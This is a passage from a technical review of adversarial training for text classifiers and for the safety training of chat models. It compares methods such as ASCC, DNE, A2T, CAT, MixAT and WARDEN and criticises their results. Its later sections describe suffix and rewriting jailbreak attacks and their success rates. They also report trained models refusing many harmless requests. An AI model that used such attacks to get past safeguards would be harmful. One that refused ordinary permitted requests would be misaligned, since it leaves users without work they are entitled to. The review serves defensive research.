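2. Project it onto the arrow to whichever of the word's 15 nearest neighbours fits it best.
3. Keep the perturbations of the quarter of words that had the largest ones in step 1, and set the rest to zero.

If r is a word's unrestricted perturbation and u* is the best-fitting arrow, the projection is

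$$\hat r = (r\cdot u^{*})\,u^{*}, \qquad u^{*} = \arg\max_{u}\; r\cdot u$$

In the example, (3, 4) becomes (3, 0), which points straight at "bad". This perturbation is easier to interpret, but moving the word towards "bad" is also what changes the label. The formula also has a gap, because if the unrestricted perturbation points away from all 15 neighbours, the word still moves backwards along the arrow to one of them.

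On IMDB, SPGD had an error rate of 6.46%, compared with 6.42% for both unrestricted perturbations and the method of Sato and colleagues, and 7.31% for ordinary training. SPGD therefore gets nearly the full benefit while leaving three quarters of the words unperturbed. It also produces less strange text than the other two methods. Under a language model trained on IMDB reviews, the original reviews had a perplexity of 117.9, which rose to 119.0 with SPGD, 122.5 with unrestricted perturbations and 123.9 with the method of Sato and colleagues. Some of this advantage is automatic, because unperturbed words can't add to the perplexity.

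The comparison of methods doesn't support the paper's conclusion that more realistic adversarial examples make better training material. The paper bases this conclusion mainly on SPGD doing better when it perturbed fewer words, but the two methods with the least realistic perturbations did just as well as SPGD.

With the best settings for all three methods, the perturbed vectors moved towards another word but tended to stay closer to the original than to any other. Staying close probably protects the label more than the choice of direction does. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* acknowledges that SPGD preserves labels only indirectly, by limiting how many words move. It suggests, but doesn't test, adding a language model trained separately on each class, so that each step would lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label while keeping the text typical of that label.

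### The region between synonyms

A list of synonyms makes it possible to replace the radius with a region that fits them. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, ask for three properties:

- The region should contain the embedding of every allowed substitute.
- It should otherwise be as small as possible, because extra space produces needlessly difficult perturbations that teach the model nothing useful.
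- It should be continuous and convex, so that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside and a gradient search can move freely.

The smallest region that meets all three conditions is the convex hull of the synonyms' embeddings. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins. Every point in it is a weighted average of the synonyms:

$$\hat v = \sum_{j} w_j v_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{\hat w_j}}{\sum_i e^{\hat w_i}}$$

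The v_j are the embeddings of the word and its synonyms. The second formula turns any set of numbers ŵ into positive weights that add up to 1, so the search can change ŵ freely without leaving the hull and needs no projection step.

Take the two-dimensional embeddings from the earlier example, in which the second number represents sentiment and a classifier predicts "positive" whenever it is above 0. Let the list for "good" contain "good" itself at (4, 1), "superb" at (7, 1) and "great" at (5, 3). The hull is a triangle. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give

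$$0.5\,(4,1) + 0.3\,(7,1) + 0.2\,(5,3) = (5.1,\; 1.4)$$

The second number is between 1 and 3 everywhere in the triangle, so "positive" is the right answer throughout. The hull includes "superb" but excludes "bad" at (4, −1), which is not possible with any radius around "good".

Some earlier defences used the smallest box that contains all the synonyms. In this example, the box runs from 4 to 7 in one direction and from 1 to 3 in the other, so its area is 6, twice that of the triangle. The extra space can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

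Most points in a hull still don't correspond to any word. Dong and colleagues' method, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), therefore penalises the entropy of the weights, −Σ w log w. The entropy is 1.03 for weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but only 0.11 for weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, so the search favours points close to a single word. For a convolutional network on IMDB, the penalty raised accuracy under the PWWS attack from 61.6% to 75.7% and clean accuracy from 80.6% to 82.2%. With a larger penalty, clean accuracy and resistance to a second attack fell. Dong and colleagues explain that the search then concentrates too much on single words to find strong perturbations.

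Training minimises the ordinary loss plus four times the divergence between the model's predictions on the clean and perturbed embeddings. These are the results for an LSTM on IMDB. The genetic attack keeps a population of altered reviews and repeatedly breeds new ones from the most successful:

| Training | Clean | Genetic attack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Radius around each word | 84.6% | 20.1% | 11.7% |
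| Box around synonyms | 76.8% | 64.7% | 59.6% |
| Gradient-chosen word swaps | 83.2% | 72.5% | 66.7% |
| ASCC | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% |

The radius in the second row is the best of several between 0.1 and 1, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain that row's low scores. The shape of the region appears to matter a lot when the attacker swaps synonyms. However, ASCC's training used the same synonym list as both attacks.

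ASCC raised BERT's accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%. Nearly 15 more errors per 100 ordinary reviews would be hard to justify unless attacks were very common. Computing time is less of a problem, since the smaller models needed about two hours on an older graphics card for IMDB and 12 to 15 hours for SNLI.

Much of the protection seems to come from the embedding table. Dong and colleagues froze the embeddings ASCC had learned and trained a new LSTM on them in the ordinary way. Its accuracy under the genetic attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% with GloVe embeddings. ASCC's gradient updates the embeddings of all the synonyms in a hull at once, which probably draws them together, so swapping one for another changes the model's input less.

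### An antonym in the list

The hull preserves the label only if every word in the list does. Suppose the list for "good" also contains "bad" by mistake. The hull now extends to (4, −1), the embedding of "bad", which a perturbation reaches by putting full weight on that word. Equal weights on "good" and "bad" give (4, 0), which is on the classifier's boundary.

If the synonym list for "good" contains "bad", the search will probably end up at "bad", because that is where the loss is highest for a positive review. The entropy penalty makes this more likely because it favours points that coincide with a real word. Training then penalises the model for changing its prediction when "good" becomes "bad". If the list for "bad" also contains "good", negative reviews train the model to keep the opposite prediction for the same words, which recreates the label conflict caused by overlapping radii.

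A hull is riskier than a radius in this respect because it includes every listed word, however far away it is. A small radius excludes a distant antonym even if nobody has checked the vocabulary.

Dong and colleagues took their list from an earlier attack, which uses each word's eight nearest neighbours in counter-fitted GloVe vectors. Counter-fitting removes many antonyms but leaves some related words with different meanings, such as "bride" and "groom". Dong and colleagues leave building a better list to future work.

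### Sampling from the hull

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020) developed a method that starts from random points in the convex hull. They "assume any perturbation within this convex hull" keeps the meaning of the sentence.

Their method, DNE, draws the weights for each word from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random positive numbers that add up to 1. Parameters close to zero put nearly all the weight on one word, as in a real swap, while very large ones give a result close to the average of all the synonyms. DNE starts from this random mix and takes gradient steps that increase the loss, training on every point along the way, as FreeLB does. At test time it classifies 16 random versions of each text and combines the predictions, giving more weight to the confident ones.

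DNE also enlarges the hull during training to include synonyms of synonyms. If an attacker has already replaced "good" with "great", the random versions at test time come from the hull around "great", which may extend well beyond the hull around "good". The model therefore needs training on that larger region.

But meaning can drift when the hull includes synonyms of synonyms. "Fine" is a synonym of both "good" and "thin", so "thin" could enter the hull around "good". Dong and colleagues point out the same problem in a different defence, which merges all directly or indirectly connected synonyms into one group. DNE reduces the risk by giving synonyms of synonyms at most half the expected weight of direct synonyms.

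Raising the weight on second-step words has much the same effect as enlarging a radius. In one setting on IMDB, Zhou and colleagues raised it from 2% to 50% of the weight of direct synonyms. Accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 75.6% to 78.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 81.6%. In another setting, leaving out second-step words lowered accuracy under the genetic attack by 45 points from 75.4%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Removing the gradient steps lowered accuracy under attack by 35 points, and using one version of each text at test time instead of 16 lowered it by 9.

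An LSTM trained with DNE on IMDB scored 88.2% on clean text and 77.2% under the genetic attack, compared with 89.8% and 0.0% after ordinary training. The loss of 1.6 points on clean text is much smaller than ASCC's, although the two sets of results come from different experiments. On SNLI, DNE raised BERT's accuracy under the genetic attack from 19.9% to 61.6% and lowered its clean accuracy from 90.5% to 89.3%.

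A simpler method that replaces each word with a random synonym, in both training and testing, scored only 27.0% under the same attack. But under PWWS it did slightly better than DNE, scoring 72.7% to DNE's 71.7%. Random swaps may therefore be enough against a simple attack but not against one that searches many combinations. Like ASCC, DNE used the same synonym list as the attackers in these tests.

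### Replacing words with VAT-D

The strictest option is to train on altered text, so that every perturbation is the difference between the embeddings of two real tokens. Park, Kim and Kang (2021), in *Consistency Training with Virtual Adversarial Discrete Perturbation*, adapted virtual adversarial training in this way. Their method, VAT-D, picks a quarter of a text's tokens at random. For each one, a BERT-like model suggests the ten tokens that best fit the context, and VAT-D chooses

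$$\hat x_m = \arg\max_{x\,\in\,\text{top 10}}\; \big(e(x) - e(x_m)\big)\cdot g_m$$

Here e(x) is the embedding of a candidate, e(x_m) is the embedding of the original token, and g_m is the gradient at that position. VAT-D chooses the candidate whose embedding lies furthest along the gradient. It makes all the replacements at once, then trains the model to give similar predictions for the original and altered texts.

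As in other virtual adversarial training, the gradient is zero at the starting point. VAT-D solves this by exaggerating the model's prediction on the original text, for example from 80% and 20% to 94% and 6%, instead of first taking a small random step. The exaggerated and original predictions differ before any word is replaced, so the gradient has a direction.

VAT-D helps most when labels are few. With ten labelled examples per class on AG News, BERT scored 79.4% with ordinary training, 82.3% with perturbed embeddings and 86.2% with VAT-D. With 2,500 examples per class, the scores were 91.6%, 91.8% and 92.3%. Choosing replacements by gradient rather than at random added about two points in the ten-example tests. On AG News, picking at random from the same ten candidates gave 83.8%.

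On the development set of ANLI, a collection of inference problems written to fool language models, RoBERTa scored 53.7% with ordinary training, 57.1% with SMART and 59.2% with VAT-D. On the test set, VAT-D led SMART by only 0.3 points. Training with VAT-D took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training.

Limiting the candidates to words that fit the context doesn't guarantee that the meaning stays the same. Some swaps were harmless, such as "rockets struck" to "rockets hit", but others changed the facts. A Polish musician became a "Warsaw" musician with a different birthday, and an album from 1990 moved to 1989. Park and colleagues point out that this hardly matters for classifying topics, since the text is still about a musician or an album, but that tasks requiring knowledge would need an extra filter. Yet they used the same replacement rule on ANLI, where a changed date can decide whether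 one sentence implies another. The model still improved, so the useful swaps must have outweighed the harmful ones.

### A2T and its quality checks

A2T ("Attacking to Training") checks its swaps more carefully. Word-substitution attacks are usually too slow to run during training, and Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed A2T to be a cheaper one. It works like this:

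1. Rank the words by the size of the loss gradient at their embeddings. This takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas TextFooler needs a separate pass for every word it deletes.
2. Replace words in that order with near neighbours from a stored table of counter-fitted vectors.
3. Reject a replacement if it is a different part of speech, or if DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, rates the new text as too different from the original.
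4. Stop when the model's answer changes.

TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, and A2T took 5,988. Most of the speedup comes from the gradient ranking. DistilBERT also uses a tenth of the memory that TextFooler's similarity checker does.

A2T first trains the model for one ordinary pass over the data. Before each of three more passes, it attacks the current model until it has produced altered texts equal in number to 20% of the training set, then trains on these together with the originals. Yoo and Qi found that attacking a smaller share of the data often gave better results.

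The adversarially trained BERT models correctly classified over 70% of the altered IMDB and Yelp texts that ordinary BERT had misclassified. Attacking the trained models directly is a harder test. Direct attacks with the same method succeeded up to 70% less often than against ordinary BERT.

Yoo and Qi also tried a version that takes its replacements from BERT's suggestions instead of the synonym table. BERT's suggestions fit the context better but are less likely to preserve the meaning. This version tended to lower accuracy on clean text and on text from other sources, while the synonym version could improve both. This difference supports the view that wrong labels cause some of the accuracy loss in adversarial training. But A2T's checks are not perfect, since Altinisik and colleagues found that its swaps lowered clean accuracy on IMDB by about a point.

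### Aligning original and altered text

SemRoDe, the method of Formento and colleagues, also trains on altered text but uses it differently. They noticed that texts with swapped words form separate clusters in the model's feature space, meaning the vectors that summarise each text just before the final classifier. SemRoDe pulls the two groups together. Its loss is

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{dist}}$$

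L_clean is the ordinary loss on the original texts, and L_dist measures how far the features of the altered texts are from those of the originals as a group. The best measure they found was the maximum mean discrepancy, which in its standard form is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(h,h') + \mathbb{E}\,k(a,a') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(h,a)$$

Here h and h′ are features of original texts, a and a′ are features of altered texts, and k is a similarity score that is highest for identical vectors. If texts are as similar to those in the other group as to those in their own, the terms cancel and the penalty is zero.

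This loss uses no labels for the altered texts, so a swap that changes the correct label does less direct harm than in A2T, which trains on the altered text with the old label. However, the penalty compares whole groups and ignores classes, so it could also pull altered positive reviews towards the original negative ones. Formento and colleagues list this as a limitation.

They ran a word-substitution attack once, on a tenth of the training data, and reused the results throughout. Repeating the attack at every pass over the data brought no significant improvement. These are the results for BERT on short movie reviews, with computing time relative to ordinary training:

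| Training | Clean | Under TextFooler | Under PWWS | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.0% | 13.8% | 21.2% | 1 |
| A2T | 86.8% | 13.8% | 18.0% | 9.1 |
| TextFooler's texts with old labels | 86.8% | 18.4% | 25.8% | 3.2 |
| TextFooler's texts with SemRoDe | 85.8% | 39.0% | 37.8% | 3.4 |

The last two rows use the same kind of altered text, so the alignment penalty produces most of the gain. With RoBERTa, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 12.0% to 54.8%, while clean accuracy fell by less than a point. FreeLB++ reached only 16.4% with BERT and took almost 13 times as long as ordinary training, though nobody had tuned it for this dataset.

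The choice of distance measure matters. Under TextFooler, BERT scored 28.6% with one alternative, 21.0% with another, and 8.0% with plain Euclidean distance, which is worse than with no penalty. SemRoDe's success therefore isn't evidence that every method of bringing the features together would work.

A2T gave no benefit against TextFooler in this comparison, which seems to conflict with the results of Yoo and Qi. Their attacks had stricter limits on changes in meaning and rarely succeeded in the first place. A2T may protect against word swaps under strict limits but not against the looser ones in SemRoDe's tests, some of which probably changed the meaning.

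### Dependence on the synonym list

ASCC and DNE had trained on the attackers' own synonyms, and an attacker is under no obligation to share a list. Li and colleagues therefore tested both methods on AG News with and without it, along with SAFER, which averages its predictions over random synonym swaps. All three used BERT:

| Defence | TextFooler, with list | TextFooler, without | TextBugger, with list | TextBugger, without |
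|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% | 42.2% | 28.2% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% | 44.2% | 37.0% |

Ordinary BERT scored 19.1% under TextFooler. Without the list, ASCC therefore kept a little under half of its improvement and DNE a little over a third. Both scored lower than FreeLB, which reached 31.6% without any list. Li and colleagues recommend that future tests assume defenders can't see the attacker's synonyms.

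The attackers' synonyms came from counter-fitted vectors, while the defenders' replacement list came from plain GloVe vectors, whose near neighbours include antonyms. Some of the drop could therefore be due to training on worse synonyms, rather than to losing access to the attackers' list.

Wrong labels are probably not the main cause. Clean accuracy was slightly higher with the GloVe list, at 92.3% against 91.4% for ASCC and 93.9% against 93.4% for DNE. Antonyms also do little harm in this task, because news items about rising prices and falling prices both belong under business. A more likely cause is that the GloVe list left out many of the attackers' words. About 70% of the words in the defenders' list also appeared in the attackers' list, and for those words the attackers' list covered 73% of the defenders' synonyms. Even so, most of the protection from DNE disappeared.

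The criticism comes partly from the methods' own developers, since three of the five people who developed DNE also worked on the benchmark. SemRoDe, which shares an author with ASCC, is the closest thing to a reply from the defenders. In that paper, Formento and colleagues trained BERT on swaps from one source of synonyms and attacked it with swaps from others. The attacks used the same search and similarity check, so they differed mainly in their source of replacement words.

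BERT scored 38.2% under TextFooler after training on swaps from WordNet, a dictionary-like database, and 39.0% after training on TextFooler's own swaps, which come from counter-fitted vectors. The scores were almost the same even though Formento and colleagues report that only 1.6% of the substitutions from the two sources overlap. A defence can therefore carry over to unfamiliar synonyms, at least on short reviews. The experiment did not include ASCC or DNE, so it is not evidence that those defences carry over.

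Formento and colleagues also argue that tests with a shared list remain useful because the popular attacks are public and a model should at least withstand them. This is reasonable for attackers who download an existing program, but anyone can build a new list from another set of word vectors.

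## Embedding perturbations in the safety training of large language models

A chat model should refuse a harmful request however someone words it, but no list of synonyms covers every rewording. For safety training, researchers have returned to perturbations that can point in any direction, as in FreeLB. In continuous adversarial training, they perturb the embeddings of harmful requests and train the model to refuse anyway. They mainly want the model to resist attacks, whereas Zhu and colleagues developed FreeLB to improve accuracy on ordinary text.

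### From labels to replies

The starting point is CAT, a method that Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. A classifier chooses from a few labels, but a chat model can write any number of harmful answers. Each training example therefore combines a harmful request with one unsafe reply and one safe reply, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." CAT works like this:

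1. Look up the embeddings of the harmful request.
2. Take ten gradient steps that make the unsafe reply more likely, keeping each token's perturbation within the radius ε.
3. On the perturbed request, train the model to make the safe reply more likely (the "toward" loss) and the unsafe reply less likely (the "away" loss).
4. Train it to give normal answers to ordinary, unperturbed requests (the "utility" loss).

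As a formula, this is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y,\hat y)}\Big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid X+\delta^{*})+\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid X+\delta^{*})\Big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{(U,v)}\Big[\log p_\theta(v\mid U)\Big]$$

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\|\delta^{(t)}\|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every } t}\;\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid X+\delta)$$

Here X stands for the embeddings of the harmful request, y for the safe reply and ŷ for the unsafe one. U stands for the embeddings of an ordinary request and v for its answer. FreeLB searches for a perturbation that makes the correct label less likely, whereas CAT searches for one that makes a particular wrong reply more likely.

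The away loss has no lower limit, because the unsafe reply can always become less likely. In early trials, models stopped answering harmless requests when training lowered this likelihood too far. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore almost switch off the toward and away losses once they fall below set thresholds. They also use seven ordinary requests for every harmful one.

### Why it costs less than searching over text

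The main alternative at the time was R2D2, a method by Mazeika and colleagues that attacks the text itself during training. The gradient only roughly predicts the effect of swapping a token, so R2D2 tests about 500 candidate texts in each of five search steps, which takes 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes per adversarial example. CAT can follow the gradient directly and needs only 10 of each, so R2D2 uses about 128 times as many passes in total.

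Xhonneux and colleagues also report that R2D2's whole training run takes 299 times as many passes as that of CAPO, a variant of CAT. For CAT itself, their totals give a factor of 708. But R2D2 attacks 64,000 harmful examples in total and CAT only 6,240, so the number of passes per example is the fairer comparison.

### Radius and first results

Xhonneux and colleagues set ε relative to the average length of the model's token embeddings. It was 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and 0.075 for Zephyr-7B, a chat model based on Mistral. For the smaller models Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini, it was 0.1 according to the main text but 0.3 according to an appendix table. All tokens can therefore move at once, each by 5% to 30% of the average embedding length.

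A perturbation with a radius of 0.05 times the typical embedding length is usually too small to turn one token into another. If two embeddings have the typical length, it reaches the midpoint between them only if their cosine similarity is at least 0.995. At a radius of 0.3 times that length, a similarity of 0.82 is enough.

The table shows how often two kinds of attack got a harmful answer from the model, and how many of 40 harmless requests it still answered. A suffix attack appends tokens to a harmful request, and a rewriting attack uses another language model to reword it.

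| Model and training | Suffix attack succeeds | Rewriting attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 25% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemma-2B, original | 70% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 90% | 100% |
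| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B, original | 42.5% | 0% | 97.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 5% | 0% | 95% |

CAPO trains without ordinary requests. It minimises (h − 1/(2β))², where h is how much training has raised the log-probability of the safe reply relative to the unsafe one. With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2. The loss penalises larger shifts as well as smaller ones, which discourages the model from drifting into refusing everything.

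The perturbations are essential to the protection. Fine-tuning Gemma with CAPO cut the suffix attack's success rate by 52.5 percentage points with perturbations and by 2.5 points, or one request out of 40, without them. A single ascent step worked about as well as ten and cut the rate by 62.5 points. But the protection depends on the perturbation's size. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the size limit, perturbations could still get a harmful answer from every model.

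They also report a correlation of 0.99 between the models' resistance to embedding perturbations and their resistance to the suffix attack. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that the calculation included only four models, so the correlation is weak evidence that one kind of resistance predicts the other.

### Adding paraphrased requests

CAT gave Mistral and Phi-3 little protection against rewriting attacks. A reworded request can have entirely different tokens, so it may lie far outside the radius around the original. *MixAT* (2025) therefore also trains on paraphrases of the harmful requests. It starts half of the training batches from a paraphrase and half from the original request, then perturbs the embeddings of both with a radius of 0.075.

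The researchers tried each of 40 harmful requests directly and with six kinds of attack, and counted a request as a failure for the model if any attempt got a harmful answer. They measured over-refusal with XSTest, which has 250 harmless requests that an overcautious model may refuse.

| Model | Broken, original | Broken, CAT | Broken, MixAT | Harmless answered, original | Harmless answered, CAT | Harmless answered, MixAT |
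|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 67.5% | 15.0% | 98.8% | 50.0% | 74.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 95.0% | 52.5% | 99.2% | 68.8% | 55.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% | 82.5% | 25.0% | 98.0% | 48.4% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 82.5% | 12.5% | 94.4% | 73.2% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 92.5% | 15.0% | 99.2% | 52.4% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 82.5% | 7.5% | 98.8% | 42.0% | 47.2% |

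MixAT protected every model much better than CAT did. But both methods made the models refuse between a quarter and three fifths of the harmless requests, and MixAT caused more refusals than CAT on four of the six models.

Standard knowledge tests hardly show this loss. On Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT lowered the score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, from 77.7% to 75.6%, while the share of harmless requests answered fell by almost 59 points. The score on MT-Bench, which rates open-ended answers, fell from 85.3 to 62.3. Xhonneux and colleagues explain that MMLU tests usually omit the chat template, the markers that indicate a conversation. A model can therefore refuse most requests in a chat and still score well on MMLU.

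The attack results are also noisy. Three rounds of attacks on the same CAT model succeeded on 70%, 40% and 55% of the requests. MixAT's results varied less, from 12.5% to 17.5%.

MixAT also costs less to train, at about $11 for Zephyr compared with $20 for CAT and $192 for R2D2, partly because it makes two passes over the data instead of CAT's five. But it needs fresh attacks on the current model throughout training. When the researchers prepared all the attacks in advance on the original model, the share of broken requests rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama-3-8B.

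### A theorem about the radius

Embedding perturbations don't correspond to any text, so it isn't obvious why training on them should protect a model against text attacks. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) prove a theorem about this question in a much simpler setting.

The model is a linear transformer, a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear step. Each prompt is a small regression problem with N examples, each pairing an input xᵢ with its output yᵢ = w · xᵢ, followed by a query whose output is missing. The weights w are hidden and change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to work out the missing output from the examples.

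The model first multiplies every input by an embedding matrix W. Training then adds a perturbation of length up to ε to each embedded example. At test time, an attacker instead changes the raw inputs of the last M examples, each by up to ρ, which stands in for appending text to a request. Fu and Wang prove an upper limit on the average error R under the worst such attack:

$$R \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

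The σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how strongly W stretches vectors in each of its main directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger training radius ε increases the denominator, which lowers the bound. This links perturbations of the embeddings in training to attacks on the input at test time.

A large singular value increases the numerator and a small one decreases the denominator, so both increase the fraction. If the two singular values are 2 and 0.5 and ε is 0, the fraction without the attack term is 16.06/0.0625, or 257. If both are 1.25, which gives the same average, the fraction is 2. Fu and Wang conclude that an embedding matrix should have singular values of similar size.

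### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem applies to a model trained on a simplified loss, which is an upper bound on the real one. Training has to start with certain blocks of weights at zero, and the embeddings can't have more dimensions than the inputs. Language models such as BERT satisfy a version of the condition on dimensions, since their embeddings have far fewer dimensions than their one-hot vectors.

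A bigger problem is that W can change during training. The bound falls as ε grows if W stays the same, but if W doubles when ε doubles, the fraction doesn't change. The simplified loss encourages this growth, because multiplying W by some number has the same effect on the loss's minimum as dividing ε by that number. Miyato and colleagues normalised their embeddings to prevent this. Fu and Wang's proof treats a term that contains W as a constant, so it doesn't account for this growth.

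The attack term also seems to be missing a factor of M. An attacker who can change M examples by ρ each can shift the squared prediction in proportion to M²ρ²/N², not Mρ²/N². This makes long attacks more damaging than the published bound implies but doesn't change the role of ε.

The theorem can't be used to measure harm from changed meaning. The correct answer to the query depends only on the hidden weights and the query, and neither training nor the attacker perturbs the query. The original answer therefore stays correct by definition, no matter how far the examples move. When the input is a request to a chat model, the original answer may not stay correct.

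The bound also leaves out the loss of usefulness. To derive it, Fu and Wang drop a term that lowers the error when the model's predictions agree with the correct answers. A one-dimensional case shows the effect. Let W be 1, let the inputs have variance 1, and let the prompt be very long. The trained model then multiplies the correct answer by 1/(1 + ε²). With the constants from the proof and no attacker, the bound and the true error (half the average squared error) are:

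| Training radius ε | Bound | True error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 0.405 |
| very large | 1.00 | 0.500 |

The bound improves even when a larger radius makes the model worse. With a very large radius, the model always answers zero, much like a chat model that refuses every request, so no attack can change its answer, but the answer is useless. The theorem therefore gives a reason why a larger radius can add resistance, but it doesn't show when the radius is too large.

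### Evening out the embedding matrix

Fu and Wang's method, ER-CAT, adds to CAT's loss a penalty that grows with the spread of the embedding matrix's singular values. They compared the two methods on six models, with ε = 0.05 for both. The win rate is the AlpacaEval score, adjusted for answer length.

| Model | Suffix attack, CAT | Suffix attack, ER-CAT | Win rate, original | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT |
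|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT gives a better balance between resistance to attacks and usefulness. On Vicuna, it raised the win rate by 28 points and attack success by only about 4, which is a good trade. But on every model, the method with the lower attack success also had the lower win rate. On Llama-3.1-8B, ER-CAT lowered attack success by one point but also lowered the win rate by 16.

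The differences may come from the lower weight on the adversarial part of the loss rather than from the new penalty. Fu and Wang set this weight to 0.5 in CAT but only 0.1 in ER-CAT, and a lower weight could by itself produce a more helpful model. They varied the weight of the new penalty from 0.2 to 1.0 and found no clear trend, which they attribute to the optimiser. They did not report a run with the lower adversarial weight and no penalty, which would separate the effects of the two changes.

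### Giving hard examples more weight

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keep the perturbations as they are and change how much each example counts. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the average of the adversarial losses L₁ to L_B in a batch with

$$T\,\log\Big(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}e^{L_i/T}\Big)$$

An example's influence on training is then proportional to e^{Lᵢ/T}. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets 55% of the weight at T = 10 and 88% at T = 1. WARDEN adjusts T during training, either by gradient steps (the "learned" version) or by solving for the best value on each batch (the "solved" version). WARDEN's own radius limits how unequal the weights can become and is unrelated to distance in embedding space.

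WARDEN can be added to CAT, CAPO or MixAT. These are some of the results, with attack success averaged over direct requests and three kinds of attack:

| Model and base method | Attacks succeed, base | Attacks succeed, WARDEN | Harmless answered, base | Harmless answered, WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO (solved) | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO (solved) | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
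| Zephyr-7B, MixAT (learned) | 1.3% | 0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT (learned) | 6.3% | 0% | 100% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT (solved) | 6.3% | 4.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT (learned) | 3.1% | 1.3% | 90% | 100% |

WARDEN usually lowered the attack success rate, with the largest drops where the base method had left many weaknesses. With MixAT, it did so without increasing refusals. But on Llama-3-8B, the version of CAT that stopped every attack also refused 35% of the harmless requests, and on Zephyr, CAPO with WARDEN refused more than half of them.

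The attack figures look much better than those in *MixAT*, mainly because the tests are easier. Zhang and colleagues average the success rates of the attacks instead of counting a request as a failure when any attack succeeds. They also leave out attacks that use another model to rewrite the request, which were among CAT's main weaknesses. Their harmless requests are the 40 simple ones from Xhonneux and colleagues, not the 250 in XSTest.

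### What a change of meaning would be here

Adversarial training keeps the label "refuse" fixed when it perturbs a harmful request. That label becomes wrong if the perturbation turns the request into one that the model should answer. Xhonneux and colleagues' harmless requests include "Tell me how to kill a linux process", which is only a few words away from a request about killing a person. If the radius around the harmful request included the harmless one, training would teach the model to refuse both, as with "good" and "bad".

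If a perturbation made a harmful request harmless, the toward loss would be wrong to train the model to apologise. The away loss would still be right, because it makes a harmful reply less likely, whatever the request means. The search also favours perturbations that lead to the unsafe reply, so there is no particular reason to expect it to move towards a harmless request.

Literal overlap is probably rare at the published radii, since few pairs of tokens are similar enough. Excessive invariance, which Tramèr and colleagues found in image models, is a more plausible cause of refusing harmless requests. A model that learns to refuse all inputs near a harmful request may also refuse harmless ones some distance outside the radius.

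An experiment on Zephyr in *MixAT* comes closest to testing this. The radius was 0.075 wherever training used perturbations:

| Harmful requests in training | Requests broken | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases, unperturbed | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Paraphrases, perturbed | 12.5% | 93.6% |
| Half paraphrases, half originals, perturbed | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| Originals, perturbed | 75.0% | 45.6% |

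Perturbing the paraphrases made almost no difference to refusals, so a radius of 0.075 doesn't cause over-refusal on its own. Over-refusal appeared when training perturbed the original requests, which are shorter than the paraphrases and, like many harmless requests, are blunt commands. Perturbed originals may be closer in meaning to harmless requests, or the model may learn to refuse short commands. Training on unperturbed originals would help distinguish these explanations, but the experiment didn't include it.

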